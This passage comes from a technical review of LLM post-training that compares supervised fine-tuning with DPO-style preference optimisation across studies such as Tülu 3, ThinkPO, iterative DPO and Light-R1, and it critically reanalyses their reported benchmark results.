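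Wang and colleagues use their theory to argue for a lower learning rate in SFT when preference optimisation follows it. In their derivation, the penalty for leaving the reference model becomes a constant, so it doesn't restrain SFT, and the lower rate is meant as a substitute. Cutting the usual SFT rate to a quarter for Llama 3 8B raised the win rate after DPO from 17.3% to 19.4%, and cutting it to a twentieth for Mistral 7B raised it from 15.6% to 21.5%. With SimPO in place of DPO, however, Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, another chat test, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%. Still, the gains with DPO are large enough that a joint method can beat the sequence at its default settings without beating a tuned version.

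### Adaptive Preference Optimization and the missing comparison

Yin and colleagues did compare a joint method with the sequence on a task that a program can check. Their Adaptive Preference Optimization changes the mixture as the model learns:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

The weight $\alpha$ on the DPO loss is the model's average probability per token for the chosen answer, written $p_\theta$ in ORPO's notation. When that probability is 0.3, the SFT loss has 70% of the weight, and when it reaches 0.9, the DPO loss has 90%. This rule also guards against likelihood displacement, because if DPO makes the chosen answer less likely, $\alpha$ falls and the SFT loss regains weight.

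For code correctness they built 3,868 pairs from solutions by human programmers and three larger models, ranked by how well they did on tests. They trained six models and sampled five programs for each of 500 new problems:

| Problems solved at least once in five attempts (%) | Original | SFT | SFT, then DPO | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.4 | 6.2 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 8.6 | 9.6 | 9.0 | 9.6 |
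| Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B | 9.4 | 14.8 | 14.6 | 11.8 |
| Magicoder 6.7B | 16.0 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 22.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 17.8 | 22.0 | 22.0 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 20.8 | 27.0 | 25.8 | 24.8 |

The correctness results don't support Yin and colleagues' conclusion that their method consistently matches or surpasses both alternatives. It beat the sequence on two models, tied on one and lost on three, and it never beat SFT. Many of these gaps are within the sampling error, which is nearly 2 points for the larger models, but the averages (16.9% for SFT, 16.0% for the sequence and 15.5% for the adaptive method) give no reason to prefer joint training. The method did better on efficiency, producing correct programs that ran faster than the dataset's own solutions more often than the sequence did on five of the six models. But three of its six efficiency scores are not multiples of 0.2%, although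 percentages of 500 problems should be.

They attribute the difference to the kind of goal. A program that passes every test can't become more correct, so they expect imitation to be enough for correctness. But the fastest known program may still have a faster alternative, which DPO could lead the model towards. Their proof that SFT is enough for correctness assumes that the model learns to reproduce the training answers perfectly, so it doesn't settle how well the model will do on new problems. The preference pairs were also off-policy, which puts DPO at a disadvantage whether it is run after SFT or mixed with it.

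Joint training has therefore not been shown to beat well-tuned SFT followed by preference optimisation on reasoning. The best result in its favour is still that of Pang and colleagues on GSM8K. However, they started from a finished chat model, so their experiment supports including imitation in the preference stage but doesn't test whether a developer can skip the SFT stage before it. For Llama 3, Meta kept both, using SFT and then DPO with a likelihood term. A fully joint method ought to beat that sequence, but none of these experiments includes it.

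In the GSM8K comparison by Lahlou and colleagues, ORPO's learning rate was so low that the model hardly changed. PAFT's GSM8K scores come from training on chat data, and its sequential training run on Llama 3 was weak. A fair test would use the same base model, worked solutions, verified pairs and computing budget for both approaches, and would tune the learning rate separately for each.

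## 2024 to 2025: what a preference stage adds, and how much supervised data must come first

Joint training has shown no clear advantage so far, so a developer will probably run SFT first and preference optimisation second. The developer then needs to know what the second stage adds and how many demonstrations the first requires. Research on open models and datasets between June 2024 and November 2025 partly answered both questions.

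### Which skills the public preference datasets improved

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had already gone through SFT. They trained it with DPO separately on each of 14 preference datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback, and tested each resulting model on 11 benchmarks grouped into six skills. The preference pairs came from web forums, human annotators and other language models.

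| Score by skill | SFT only | Lowest and highest after DPO | After DPO on the better UltraFeedback version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 55.4 | 54.7–55.7 | 55.3 |
| Reasoning | 47.8 | 46.0–50.9 | 50.9 |
| Coding | 45.1 | 37.7–46.6 | 45.9 |
| Truthfulness | 56.6 | 54.7–69.3 | 69.3 |
| Safety | 91.8 | 58.1–93.1 | 91.9 |
| Following instructions | 44.2 | 43.4–52.8 | 52.8 |

UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by nearly 13 points and instruction following by nearly 9, but reasoning by only 3. No dataset changed factual knowledge by more than a point. The very low safety scores came from Chatbot Arena, a site where volunteers vote on answers, so the volunteers may often have preferred the less careful answer.

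One of the datasets, PRM800k, does contrast correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. Its 6,949 pairs raised reasoning by 1.9 points. The general chat pairs in the 2023 Arena set, which is three times the size, raised it by 2.4. This only weakly supports the idea that a model learns whatever distinguishes the two answers in a preference pair. The reasoning gain from chat pairs also did not recur when Ivison and colleagues repeated the recipe on Llama 3 8B. Truthfulness again rose by 12 points, but reasoning fell from 58.6 to 56.2.

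PPO outperformed DPO on the same preference data by an average of 1.3 points on reasoning and 2.9 on coding across five datasets. The PPO models were much more likely to write out a chain of thought without being shown an example, which may explain the reasoning gain. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and prompts from the GSM8K training set, PPO raised GSM8K accuracy from 46% to 62%. However, a PPO run on UltraFeedback took about three days, compared with nine hours for DPO.

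### Tülu 3, stage by stage

Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, released the data, code and intermediate models for a complete recipe, so the contribution of each stage is visible. They took Llama 3.1 base models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, ran SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then DPO, then RLVR. They made most of the preference pairs as follows:

1. They collected prompts, some from the SFT data and some new. To some they added a constraint that a program can check, such as a required number of paragraphs.
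2. For each prompt, they picked four models at random from a pool and had each write an answer. For some prompts, one answer came from Tülu 3's own SFT model, which made those pairs partly on-policy.
3. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness.
4. They chose the answer with the highest average and rejected a random lower-rated one, as Zephyr's developers had done.

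If the four averages were 4.75, 4.5, 3.0 and 2.0, the gap in the resulting pair could be anything from 0.25 to 2.75. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 271,409 pairs. (In 2025 another group matched these pairs with much cheaper ones, written by two weak models.)

In trial runs, adding new prompts improved the results, but making more pairs from the same prompts did not. Including answers from the SFT model also helped. To teach precise instruction following, Lambert and colleagues had GPT-4o relax one constraint in a prompt, then used an answer to the relaxed prompt as the rejected answer to the original. These pairs raised scores on IFEval, a test of constraints that a program can check. Pairs aimed at mathematics and code did not improve those skills, so the team left them out of the final mixture.

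The scores after each stage differ sharply between mathematics and chat. AlpacaEval 2 here is the length-controlled win rate.

| Model and test | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MATH | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 76.2 | 84.3 | 87.6 |
| 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 |
| 70B, MATH | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| 70B, GSM8K | 91.1 | 93.5 | 93.5 |
| 70B, AlpacaEval 2 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
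| 405B, MATH | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| 405B, GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.2 | 95.5 |
| 405B, AlpacaEval 2 | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO added about 20 points on the chat test at every size. Some of that gain may arise because GPT-4 models both rated the preference pairs and judged the test. In mathematics, DPO accounted for most of the improvement after SFT in the two smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 10.5 points on MATH from DPO and only 1.7 from RLVR, although RLVR trained directly on MATH problems. But at 405 billion parameters, DPO lowered the score by 3.5 points and RLVR raised it by 7.4. DPO also lowered the smallest model's HumanEval score from 86.2 to 83.9 and its safety score from 93.1 to 87.2.

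It's a little surprising that the MATH score rose so much without the targeted mathematics pairs. The ordinary mixture still drew on mathematics prompts from the SFT data, and GPT-4o probably preferred correct solutions to many of them. Clearly stated final answers may also have helped. The team found that extracting the final answer more flexibly could raise a model's MATH score by up to 10 points, and although it used the flexible method throughout, a model that states its answer clearly might still score better.

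The stage scores don't show that the rejected answers were necessary, because no control model was given more SFT instead of preference training. More demonstrations might have produced part of the same gain. Average scores were still rising with more SFT data when Lambert and colleagues stopped adding it, because they had set the other prompts aside for the preference stage. Removing the mathematics data from SFT lowered the smallest model's scores by 12.1 points on GSM8K and 8.0 on MATH, so the two stages had effects of similar size.

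Tuning mattered a great deal. In early trials on UltraFeedback, the starting model averaged 55.7 across the test suite. Length-normalised DPO scored between 46.8 and 57.3, depending on the learning rate, $\beta$ and number of passes. Plain DPO scored 55.2, but the team reports only one setting for it, compared with six for the length-normalised version.

The preference stage may also prepare a model for RLVR. RLVR could reach the same reward on the training problems from either an SFT model or a DPO model, but the SFT model had to move further from its starting point. Starting from the stronger model usually led to better results on test problems.

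### Dividing a fixed number of examples

Lambert and colleagues had to divide their prompts between the two stages, and Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) studied that choice systematically in *Balancing the Budget*. They asked how a developer who can afford a fixed number of annotated examples for one task should divide them between demonstrations and preference pairs.

They tried budgets from 100 to 20,000 examples and gave SFT 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of each. For example, with a budget of 10,000 and a 25% SFT share, a model trained on 2,500 demonstrations and then on 7,500 preference pairs. They mainly used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, with checks on four smaller models. They trained a separate model for each of four tasks, and made over 1,000 training runs in total.

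| Task | Demonstrations | Preference pairs | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation | Reddit posts with their summaries | Human comparisons of summaries | Wins against a reference summary, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Top-rated answers from HelpSteer, a set of rated replies | Highest-rated against lowest-rated answers | Wins against a reference answer, judged by GPT-4o |
| Instruction following | Tülu 3's constrained prompts | Tülu 3's constrained prompts | IFEval |
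| Grade-school mathematics | GPT-4o's correct solutions to GSM8K training problems | A small model's solutions to Tülu 3's problems, scored by GPT-4o | GSM8K |

Below 1,000 examples, SFT alone gave the best results. As the number of examples grew, the best mixture included a larger share of preference pairs. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, training on 5,000 examples with 25% used for SFT worked as well as training on 20,000 with 75% used for SFT. Replacing DPO with KTO gave a similar pattern.

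The four-fold saving comes from comparing a budget of 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs with one of 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. The number of pairs is similar, so the main difference is 13,750 extra demonstrations that brought little benefit. The comparison is also between a good mixture and a poor one. Raghavendra and colleagues acknowledge that even the best mixture improved mathematics only modestly over SFT alone.

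In mathematics, the demonstrations and the pairs also used different problems, which further complicates the comparison. A set of 20,000 demonstrations is much larger than GSM8K's training set, so it must include several solutions to many problems, whereas the pairs used new problems. This gives the pairs an advantage at large budgets, but the demonstrations' problems came from the same source as the test, which favours SFT. An experiment that used the same problems for both methods, and included continued SFT on the chosen solutions, would separate these effects from the value of the rejected answers.

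### The cold-start problem

Increasing the share of preference pairs helped only while some SFT data remained. When Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO directly on a base model, the smaller models improved little on any task. Larger models learned to summarise and follow instructions with enough pairs, but improved only modestly in mathematics. The researchers call this the cold-start problem. Using less than 10% of the budget for SFT first raised scores on analytical benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20% over preference training alone.

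To find out why, they read 50 answers to GSM8K test questions from each of several versions of Llama 3.1 8B. They recorded whether the final answer was correct, whether the model reasoned in several steps, and whether it used the exact format specified in the system prompt, with numbered steps and the result on its own line. The base model often replied with a word or phrase. After training on 10,000 preference pairs, it attempted more reasoning, but it didn't reliably follow the format and its accuracy barely improved. After 1,000 demonstrations followed by 9,000 pairs, it followed the format much more reliably and was much more accurate.

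In one question, Gloria is choosing between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other costs twice as much. Together the heels cost $5 less than the boots, so the boots cost $104.

| Training | What the model wrote |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | The boots cost $200, with no working |
| 1,000 demonstrations | Numbered steps that reach $99 for the heels, then subtract 5 to get $94 |
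| 10,000 pairs | Numbered lines that soon repeat one meaningless sum, with no final answer |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 pairs | Numbered steps that reach $99, then add 5 to get $104 |

The average lengths of the 50 answers fit this example. The training solutions averaged 457 characters, and answers from the model trained with both stages averaged 446. Answers from the model trained only on pairs averaged 568, and much of their text was rambling.

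Raghavendra and colleagues attribute the problem to the reference model. Step-by-step solutions are far from what the base model usually writes, and DPO penalises the model for moving away from its reference. A short SFT stage brings the reference model close to the desired style, so DPO then needs to change the model less. They tested this by lowering $\beta$ below 0.1, which weakens the penalty, and running DPO on the base model with 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Mathematics scores rose slightly, which supports the explanation, but one would expect a larger rise if the penalty were the main obstacle.

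The way they made the pairs suggests another cause. Both solutions in each pair came from a Llama model that had already had SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, so both would usually contain numbered steps. DPO trains on the difference between the two solutions, so it teaches the model little about a format they share, whereas SFT trains the model on that format directly. The repetition in Gloria's case also resembles what the squeezing effect would produce, since a base model gives formatted solutions a low probability.

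GPT-4o's scoring gave some weight to format. A correct solution in the exact format scored 5, a correct one with a format flaw scored 4, and a wrong one in perfect format scored 3. A pair scored 5 and 4 therefore trains the model only on format, perhaps just to drop a phrase from the last line. A pair scored 4 and 3 favours the correct solution despite its format flaw. It's hard to say how much of the cold-start problem would remain if the pairs set a worked solution against a bare answer.

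The runs without SFT also depended on the 1,000 demonstrations used to train the model that wrote the solutions in the preference pairs, but their budgets don't count these. A developer with only 1,000 examples would need all of them to train that model.

### What a budget buys

So far a demonstration and a preference pair have each counted as one example, but they don't cost the same. At GPT-4o's prices in February 2025, Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0023 for each mathematics demonstration and $0.0011 for each preference annotation. With $10, a developer could buy about 4,350 demonstrations, or 1,000 demonstrations for $2.30 and 7,000 pairs for the remaining $7.70. The second option gives SFT 12.5% of the examples and 23% of the money, and the study's results generally favour this kind of split.

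Using human annotators changes the cost of data more than it changes the choice between SFT alone and adding preference data. The study cites estimates of $0.50 to $1.00 for a written demonstration and $0.67 for a preference judgement, and puts the cost ratio of demonstrations to judgements between 2:1 and 1:1. Those estimates give ratios from 1.5:1 down to 0.75:1, so at the low end a demonstration is cheaper than a judgement. When Raghavendra and colleagues recalculated their results under ratios from 10:1 to 1:5, SFT alone was worthwhile only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than judgements.

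To limit the cost of so many runs, they trained only small adapters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA), and did not repeat the comparison with all the weights free to change. An adapter limits how a model can change, which might make it harder for DPO to teach a base model a new format, or might reduce what SFT gains from thousands of extra demonstrations. The best split could therefore be different under full training. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, so the study can't explain why the preference stage lowered the MATH score of the 405-billion-parameter Tülu 3.

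Training one task at a time also doesn't test for the problem Lambert and colleagues faced, where data for one skill can damage another. A general assistant may need demonstrations of many formats before preference training, and 1,000 examples might not cover them. Raghavendra and colleagues also used the same learning rates for every split and, apart from the cold-start test, the same $\beta$. Given how much these settings changed Tülu 3's scores, the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern of some SFT first and mostly preference pairs afterwards.

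### How good the common preference datasets are

Counting pairs also assumes that the chosen answer is really better. *When Data is the Algorithm* tested this on five public datasets by scoring both answers in every pair with a separate reward model. In four of them (Tülu 3's pairs, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer and a general mixture named after ORPO), the chosen answer scored higher in only 70 to 80% of pairs. In the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, it scored higher more often, perhaps because a missing feature or a syntax error is easier to recognise.

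A disagreement doesn't prove that the label is wrong, because the reward model also makes mistakes and many pairs, especially in HelpSteer, contain answers of nearly equal quality. However, a second reward model gave similar results. If a quarter of the labels on otherwise similar pairs really were wrong, the DPO loss would be lowest when the model preferred the better answer with a probability of 75%, a scaled margin of only 1.1. With correct labels, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew.

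The researchers then trained the same two SFT models on each dataset with the same settings:

| Preference data used for DPO | Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | Qwen2.5 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 76.2 | 12.1 | 71.3 | 36.2 |
| Tülu 3 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 76.8 | 43.1 |
| ORPO mixture | 82.0 | 20.4 | 77.3 | 41.9 |
| UltraFeedback | 78.5 | 18.8 | 74.9 | 39.2 |
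| HelpSteer | 76.9 | 14.9 | 71.9 | 37.7 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 76.4 | 15.1 | 72.2 | 36.3 |
| UltraMix | 82.5 | 23.6 | 82.7 | 49.6 |

No dataset lowered either mathematics score. Tülu 3's pairs again raised Llama's MATH score by about 10.5 points, despite a different test procedure and a much lower starting score, so that gain seems robust at this size. HelpSteer, with its many near-ties, had little effect. The code pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but cut its ARC score from 55.0 to 45.1. The HumanEval gain shows that targeted pairs can work, even though Tülu 3's own code pairs failed.

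UltraMix, in the last row, is the team's own selection from all five datasets. It has about 190,000 pairs, 30% fewer than the full Tülu 3 set. The first version kept pairs with well-written prompts, a chosen answer that the reward model also preferred, and a sufficiently high reward. It did worse than Tülu 3's pairs at instruction following and code, so the team added 17,000 mathematics and code pairs, then 3,000 more for information seeking and reasoning. They relaxed the standard for prompts in the last batch. The final mixture had the highest average on all eight models tested. But the team used scores on these benchmarks to decide what to add, so some of the mixture's lead probably comes from fitting it to the tests.

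## 2025: preference training after long reasoning traces

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. Its training recipe had no DPO stage, unlike the sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR that Lambert and colleagues had published in November 2024. Most groups that copied DeepSeek-R1 used SFT, reinforcement learning or both. A few kept testing whether preference pairs could improve a model that had already learned to reason at length, and they measured mostly small gains in mathematics.

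### DeepSeek-R1 and the recipes that followed

DeepSeek began with R1-Zero, a base model that it trained by reinforcement learning alone. Rules supplied the reward, by checking the final answer and the format. The model made 16 attempts at each problem, and GRPO turned each attempt's reward $r_i$ into an advantage relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

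Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and score 1, and the rest score 0. The correct attempts then have an advantage of +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58, so training makes the correct attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO therefore already contrasts right answers with wrong ones, as a preference pair does, and it uses fresh attempts throughout training. A developer who has the resources to run GRPO has less need for a separate preference stage.

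*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, while its responses grew steadily longer. The model began to check its own work and to write "wait" in the middle of solutions. However, its text was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek therefore began R1's training with SFT on a few thousand readable examples, followed by reinforcement learning, more SFT and a second round of reinforcement learning.

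DeepSeek used preference pairs only as earlier methods had, to train a reward model. It trained this model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs, all from questions that needed no reasoning. It applied preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use risked teaching the language model to exploit the reward model's errors. It also kept the chosen and rejected answers similar in length so that the reward model would not simply favour long ones.

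For smaller models, DeepSeek used plain SFT, fine-tuning existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 (*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, 2026). *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that DeepSeek also tried large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter model, but imitating R1 worked better. Open projects such as Sky-T1, OpenThinker and Bespoke-Stratos also fine-tuned small models on long chains of thought from larger ones.

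This differed sharply from 2024, when Meta trained Llama 3 in six rounds of SFT and DPO with no online reinforcement learning, according to the newsletter Interconnects. DPO remained in use, however. An overview of open recipes by Argonne National Laboratory (2026) includes some that go straight from SFT to GRPO, but also Olmo 3 and SmolLM3, which kept a preference stage.

### Thinking Preference Optimization

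Imitating long chains works well until the supply of them runs out. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Preference Optimization*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Bespoke-Stratos, a set of 17,000 questions with long answers from R1. On MATH500, a set of 500 MATH problems, the model's accuracy, the length of its answers and its use of words such as "wait" and "hmm" all rose quickly, then levelled off after about 1,200 training steps. Since new long chains are expensive, the researchers looked for a way to get more out of the old ones. Their method, ThinkPO, has four steps:

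1. Take a question from the SFT data and use R1's long answer as the chosen answer.
2. Have Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which reasons more briefly, write a short answer to the same question, and use it as the rejected answer.
3. Keep the pairs in which both answers reach the same result, which gave 8,080 pairs, and add 2,000 in which the results differ.
4. Run ordinary DPO on the SFT model with $\beta = 0.01$.

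In four fifths of the pairs, the chosen and rejected answers therefore give the same result. For the question about Natalia's clips, the rejected answer could be two correct lines that give 72, while the chosen answer could be a page of reasoning that reaches 72, expresses doubt and adds up the clips again.

Yang and colleagues applied ThinkPO to their own SFT model and to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, one of DeepSeek's fine-tuned models. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, and OlympiadBench contains olympiad problems.

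| Before → after ThinkPO | Own SFT model, accuracy (%) | Own SFT model, tokens per answer | DeepSeek's model, accuracy (%) | DeepSeek's model, tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.8 → 83.4 | 5,603 → 7,568 | 87.4 → 91.2 | 2,577 → 3,021 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 → 26.7 | 21,579 → 23,901 | 56.7 → 43.3 | 11,419 → 12,875 |
| GPQA Diamond | 35.4 → 36.9 | 5,845 → 7,933 | 47.0 → 49.5 | 4,895 → 5,604 |
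| GSM8K | 93.9 → 93.0 | 1,310 → 1,599 | 87.2 → 87.6 | 619 → 668 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 → 46.9 | 11,251 → 14,200 | 58.6 → 58.6 | 7,196 → 7,383 |

According to the abstract, ThinkPO raised accuracy by 8.6% and output length by 25.9%. Both figures are averages of the relative changes on the five tests. The SFT model's average accuracy rose by only 2.1 percentage points, from 55.3% to 57.4%. Most of the 8.6% comes from AIME, where the model solved eight of the 30 problems instead of six, a relative gain of a third. Without AIME, the average relative gain is just over 2%.

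The abstract's other headline result is that DeepSeek's model rose from 87.4% to 91.2% on MATH500. It omits that the model solved four fewer AIME problems, which lowered its average over the five tests from 67.4% to 66.0%. Yang and colleagues rightly caution that a few problems can change an AIME score a lot, but the same caution applies to the 8.6% improvement, most of which comes from two extra problems.

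Another weakness of the MATH500 gain is that ThinkPO may have trained DeepSeek's model on some of the test problems. ThinkPO draws its questions from Bespoke-Stratos, and Wen, Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Light-R1* that 125 questions in that set match MATH500 problems, either exactly or except for the numbers. The model improved most on MATH500, by 19 problems.

The best evidence for ThinkPO comes from a third model, Bespoke-Stratos-7B, which Yang and colleagues tested at three levels of sampling randomness. Average accuracy across the three levels rose on all five tests, and the overall mean rose from 52.4% to 54.7%. A gain of about two percentage points on similar models therefore seems plausible.

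### Better reasoning or more tokens

Yang and colleagues wanted longer answers because models tend to be more accurate when they use more tokens on a problem. Their accuracy gains are therefore hard to interpret, since the preference pairs might have taught the models to reason better or only to write longer answers.

One example shows how closely the two are connected. The question asks how many two-digit numbers divide both 100 and 150, and the correct answer is three (10, 25 and 50). The SFT model called 10 a single-digit number and answered two. The ThinkPO model also got two at first, but it counted again in a different way and got three, then went back and forth several times before settling on three.

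Extra length doesn't always help, though. On GSM8K, the first model's answers became 22% longer and its accuracy fell slightly. On AIME, DeepSeek's model wrote 13% more and solved fewer problems.

Two experiments in the paper bear on whether the models were simply learning to write more. In one, Yang and colleagues trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on three sets of 1,000 pairs, with average length gaps of 621, 1,525 and 4,758 between the long and short answers. Average accuracy was 58.2% with the narrowest gap, 55.2% with the middle one and 55.7% with the widest, compared with 55.8% before ThinkPO. If the models were simply learning to write more, one would expect the widest gap to help most. Nearly all of the difference between the sets again comes from AIME, and without it they are within 0.6 points of each other. The researchers give only accuracy for these runs, so it's unclear whether the narrow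 gap also produced shorter answers.

In the other experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on short worked solutions instead of long ones, then applied ThinkPO with the usual pairs. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 57.8% to 59.0%, far below the 82.8% of the model that had imitated long chains. Training a model to prefer long chains to short ones is evidently a poor substitute for training it to imitate them. This fits the cold-start problem Raghavendra and colleagues described.

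The longer answer in a pair also has more influence on DPO's margin, and in ThinkPO the chosen answer is the longer one. The model can therefore lower the loss mainly by making the chosen answer more likely, so ThinkPO may work partly as further SFT on the same answers. ThinkPO should also cause little likelihood displacement, since Razin and colleagues found that the pairs least prone to it often had a longer chosen answer.

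The experiments lack three controls that would settle the matter. The first would use preference pairs of equal length. The second would give the SFT model as many tokens as the ThinkPO model, for instance by letting it sample more answers and take a vote. The third would continue SFT on the chosen answers at ThinkPO's much lower learning rate. The plateau in the first training stage suggests that more SFT wouldn't have helped, but the researchers observed that plateau only at the ordinary SFT learning rate.

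### Iterative DPO as a cheaper alternative to reinforcement learning

Preference pairs can raise accuracy without making answers longer if the label depends on correctness. Tu, Lin and colleagues showed this in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO* (March 2025), using a loop much like Iterative RPO's but without the likelihood term. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model already strong in mathematics, and used no SFT. They ran six rounds on 8,000 of the harder MATH training problems. Progress nearly stopped after three rounds, so they sampled more randomly in later rounds to get more varied solutions.

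They compared the result with two models that other groups had trained from the same base by RLVR, also on 8,000 problems:

| Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of five tests (%) | MATH500 (%) | Graphics processors and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 64.8 | – |
| Iterative DPO | 48.2 | 74.8 | 4 A800s, under a day |
| SimpleRL-Zero | 48.8 | 77.2 | 32 H100s, 1.5 days |
| PURE-VR | 47.7 | 79.8 | 8 A100s, 1 day |

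The whole DPO run could also be done on a single processor in about three days. It used about a twelfth as many processor-days as SimpleRL-Zero, which ran on faster H100 chips. The saving over PURE-VR was smaller, at about half.

Tu and colleagues conclude that iterative DPO performs as well as reinforcement learning. The averages support this, but two of the five tests have only 40 and 30 problems, and DPO did especially well on one of them. On the three larger tests, iterative DPO averaged 49.0%, close to SimpleRL-Zero's 49.4% but well behind PURE-VR's 52.8%. It would be fairer to say that iterative DPO performs nearly as well with much less computation.

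Accuracy rose over the six rounds while answer length stayed roughly constant, so longer answers can't explain the gain. The base model already checked its work, using phrases such as "Let's re-evaluate" in its solutions, and DPO strengthened this tendency.

In a separate experiment with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, one round of DPO on pairs labelled only by their final answers raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 64.2% to 74.2%. Pass@8 barely changed, going from 87.8% to 87.6%. This suggests that the training made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but didn't help it solve new ones.

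The same experiment also tested SFT. Averaged over four mathematics tests, the model scored 56.7% before training and 63.0% after that round of DPO on its own answers. SFT on solutions by DeepSeek-V3, a far larger model, raised the score to 62.5%. SFT on the datasets' own solutions, rewritten step by step, lowered it to 45.7%, which the researchers attributed to the poor quality of those solutions. For a strong base model, training on its own right and wrong attempts helped about as much as training on a better model's demonstrations. Training on its own attempts barely helped Llama 3.1 8B, which went from 25.4% to 25.7%.

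Llama models can benefit when they start out stronger. Hugging Face's guide *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) cites experiments by Meta researchers on the finished chat version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model initially scored 47.4% on MATH500. DPO on a fixed set of pairs raised this to 53.7%, DPO on continually refreshed pairs to 58.7%, and GRPO to 58.1%. In these experiments, fresh samples made more difference than the choice between DPO and GRPO. Tu and colleagues nevertheless expect reinforcement learning to outperform DPO in long training runs, because DPO explores too little to keep improving.

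### The preference stage in Light-R1 and SmolLM3

Wen and colleagues built Light-R1 to approach the performance of DeepSeek's models using only public data, and reported scores after each stage. They started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and ran SFT on R1's correct answers, first to about 76,000 problems and then to the 3,000 hardest. For the preference stage they used NCA, one of the losses that had beaten DPO on Eurus. The chosen answers were correct solutions by R1, and the rejected answers were the SFT model's failed attempts, some more than 32,000 tokens long.

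| Light-R1, accuracy (%) | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.6 | 13.6 | 48.8 |
| SFT on 76,000 problems | 69.0 | 57.4 | 64.3 |
| SFT on the 3,000 hardest | 73.0 | 64.3 | 60.6 |
| Preference stage | 75.8 | 63.4 | 61.8 |
| Merge of several versions | 76.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 |

The preference stage raised the score on one year's AIME by 2.8 points and lowered it on the other's by 0.9. Wen and colleagues average 64 attempts per problem, so their scores are far steadier than Yang's, but repeated tests can still differ by about a point. The average gain of about one point across the two years is therefore negligible. SFT on 3,000 hard problems had added 4.0 and 6.9 points.

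The same 3,000 demonstrations also improved DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the model whose AIME score had fallen after ThinkPO. Its score rose from 55.5% to 59.1% on the 2024 problems and from 39.2% to 44.3% on the 2025 problems. For that model, the evidence for well-chosen demonstrations is stronger than the evidence for preference pairs. Reinforcement learning with GRPO took 42 hours on 128 processors for a 14-billion-parameter version and added only 1.7 and 1.3 points.

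Wen and colleagues had previously used pairs in which the model wrote both answers. For hard problems, they found that R1's solutions worked better as the chosen answers, though they give no figures. On-policy data is usually preferred, but this result makes sense if the model seldom solves such problems and so has few correct solutions of its own to learn from.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning, a small model, gained more from DPO. It was trained in two stages on R1's reasoning, then with DPO on sampled solutions, then with reinforcement learning. *The Smol Training Playbook* reproduces its scores after each stage. The DPO stage raised MATH500 from 89.3% to 93.6%, AIME 2024 from 43.3% to 50.0% and GPQA Diamond from 48.3% to 49.0%. The MATH500 gain is the most convincing, since the 6.7-point gain on AIME amounts to two problems.

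SmolLM3, Hugging Face's 3-billion-parameter model, can either reason at length or answer directly. According to Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), the developers trained the model on 140 billion tokens of reasoning text, then ran SFT, then a preference stage. For direct answers, they used Tülu 3's preference pairs. For long reasoning, they used Qwen3-32B to generate the chosen answers and the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B to generate the rejected ones. Olmo 3 also used this design later that year.

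They replaced DPO with anchored preference optimisation (APO). The version they chose, APO-zero, scores each answer separately against the reference model:

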